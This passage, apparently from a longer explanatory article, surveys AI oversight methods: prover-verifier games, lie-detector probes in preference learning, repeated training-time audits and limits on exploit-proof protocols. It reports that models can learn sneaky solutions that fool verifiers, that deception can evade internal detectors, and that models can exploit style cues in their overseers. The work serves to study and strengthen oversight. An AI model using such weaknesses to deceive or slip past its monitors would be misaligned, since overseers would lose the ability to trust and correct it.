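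The game may not always prevent cue reliance. With a different reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions seem to have developed distinct styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise those styles instead of the errors. The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was extremely small, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

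The checkable solutions were also less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The model scored about 60%, compared with about 80% for one trained only to be correct, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). To reduce this loss, Kim and Lee train one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form, rewarding the second only if it keeps the first one's answer. On a test set, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method scored 22.3%. However, the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

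*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a solution can look easy to follow, with each step seeming to fit the next, yet skip reasoning that only a strong model can fill in. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a more direct approach in which developers train a model to write in a fixed structure, extract its individual claims, and reward the ones that match known facts. Like the prover-verifier games, this needs problems with known answers, and developers would have to hope that the habit carries over to problems without them.

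### Signals the model doesn't write

An overseer can use a model's internal activity as well as its text. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise deception from activity in a model's middle layer. When training data is labelled, an expensive and reliable reviewer judges the responses the classifier flags, and a cheaper reviewer judges the rest. The model never earns reward directly for escaping the detector, which reduces its incentive to disguise its internal activity.

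The method worked better on larger models. With the detector set to catch 99% of deceptive responses in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. Both rates are far higher than a 1% miss rate would suggest. Training probably favoured the kinds of deception the detector missed, even though the detector influenced only the labels.

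False alarms are the main practical problem. When set to catch 90% of deceptive responses, a detector trained on matching data flagged about 3 in every 1,000 honest responses from a large Llama model, while detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 37 and 140. For a large Qwen model, the number rose from 19 with matching data to between 430 and 670 with other datasets, so the expensive reviewer would have to read around half of the honest responses.

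Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that the lies in their experiments were always recognisable from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have done better. Internal signals would matter more where the text doesn't reveal the lie, but such cases are harder to test. A deception detector also has no deception to find when a model is simply mistaken. This may partly explain why a similar method failed in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where training for approval had made wrong answers more convincing.

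### Fresh audits after each round of training

Training may change how well a cue predicts correctness. After each round, an auditor can draw new questions with known answers, collect the current model's explanations, and measure how strongly each cue goes with correctness. Repeating the two-by-two audit at the same time shows whether the overseers have changed as well. The raters at Google DeepMind changed, and so did the kind of help that worked best for them.

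Large shifts in a cue's validity are easier to detect than small ones. About 100 answers per round will usually reveal a fall from 0.6 to 0.2, but detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 takes roughly 750 per round. Developers therefore have to decide whether to audit enough answers to catch a small decline early or only enough to catch a large one.

Developers must keep the audit results out of the reward. Otherwise the model will be trained to satisfy the audit too, and the audit's cues will fail as the warning signs in written reasoning did in Google's small training run. Developers can also optimise for the audit by accident if they train ten versions of a model and keep the one with the best audit score, though this effect is much weaker than that of training on the audit. They can reduce this risk by holding back a second set of questions that nobody uses to choose between versions.

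### Can a protocol be made impossible to exploit?

An oversight protocol can be safe from exploitation on some narrow tasks. For example, an overseer who looks at every border on a coloured map can't be fooled about whether two neighbouring countries have the same colour. For open-ended explanations, a protocol is safe only if the overseer rejects every wrong answer, whatever explanation the system can write for it. If training can find one wrong answer and explanation that the overseer accepts, the system can exploit the protocol.

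The mathematical guarantees assume that this problem doesn't arise. Kirchner and colleagues analyse a game in which the verifier commits to a rule and the prover then responds as well as it can. They prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect solution. Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem, but their proof requires a perfect classifier to be among the possible verifiers. A person with 45 seconds to check a solution is not a perfect classifier and can't choose to become one. Kirchner and colleagues also say that there is no guarantee that training real models will reach the equilibrium efficiently. The guarantees for debate also assume that people judge the small questions correctly. Adding a jury helps only with mistakes that its members don't share.

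Developers can measure how hard a protocol is to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against each verifier and counted the training steps before one succeeded. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until the fourth round of training. When it had a hundredth, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. The researchers acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every possible attacker.

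If overseers catch all of 300 planted errors, we can be 95% confident that they miss at most about 1% of errors of that kind. This bound doesn't hold for errors that a system has selected because they are hard to catch. A dishonest debater could similarly select the questions that judges get wrong.

The two-by-two audit bounds a different risk, from a system that can change only the polish of its answers. Such a system can't push the overseer's gap below 5 points, and giving every answer the same style keeps the gap at 25. The system may have other cues to exploit, so auditors should also train an attacker that is free to use any cue and report how much worse the overseer becomes. That result covers only attacks that take no more effort than the auditors spent, so developers who train a system for longer will need to test against a stronger attacker.
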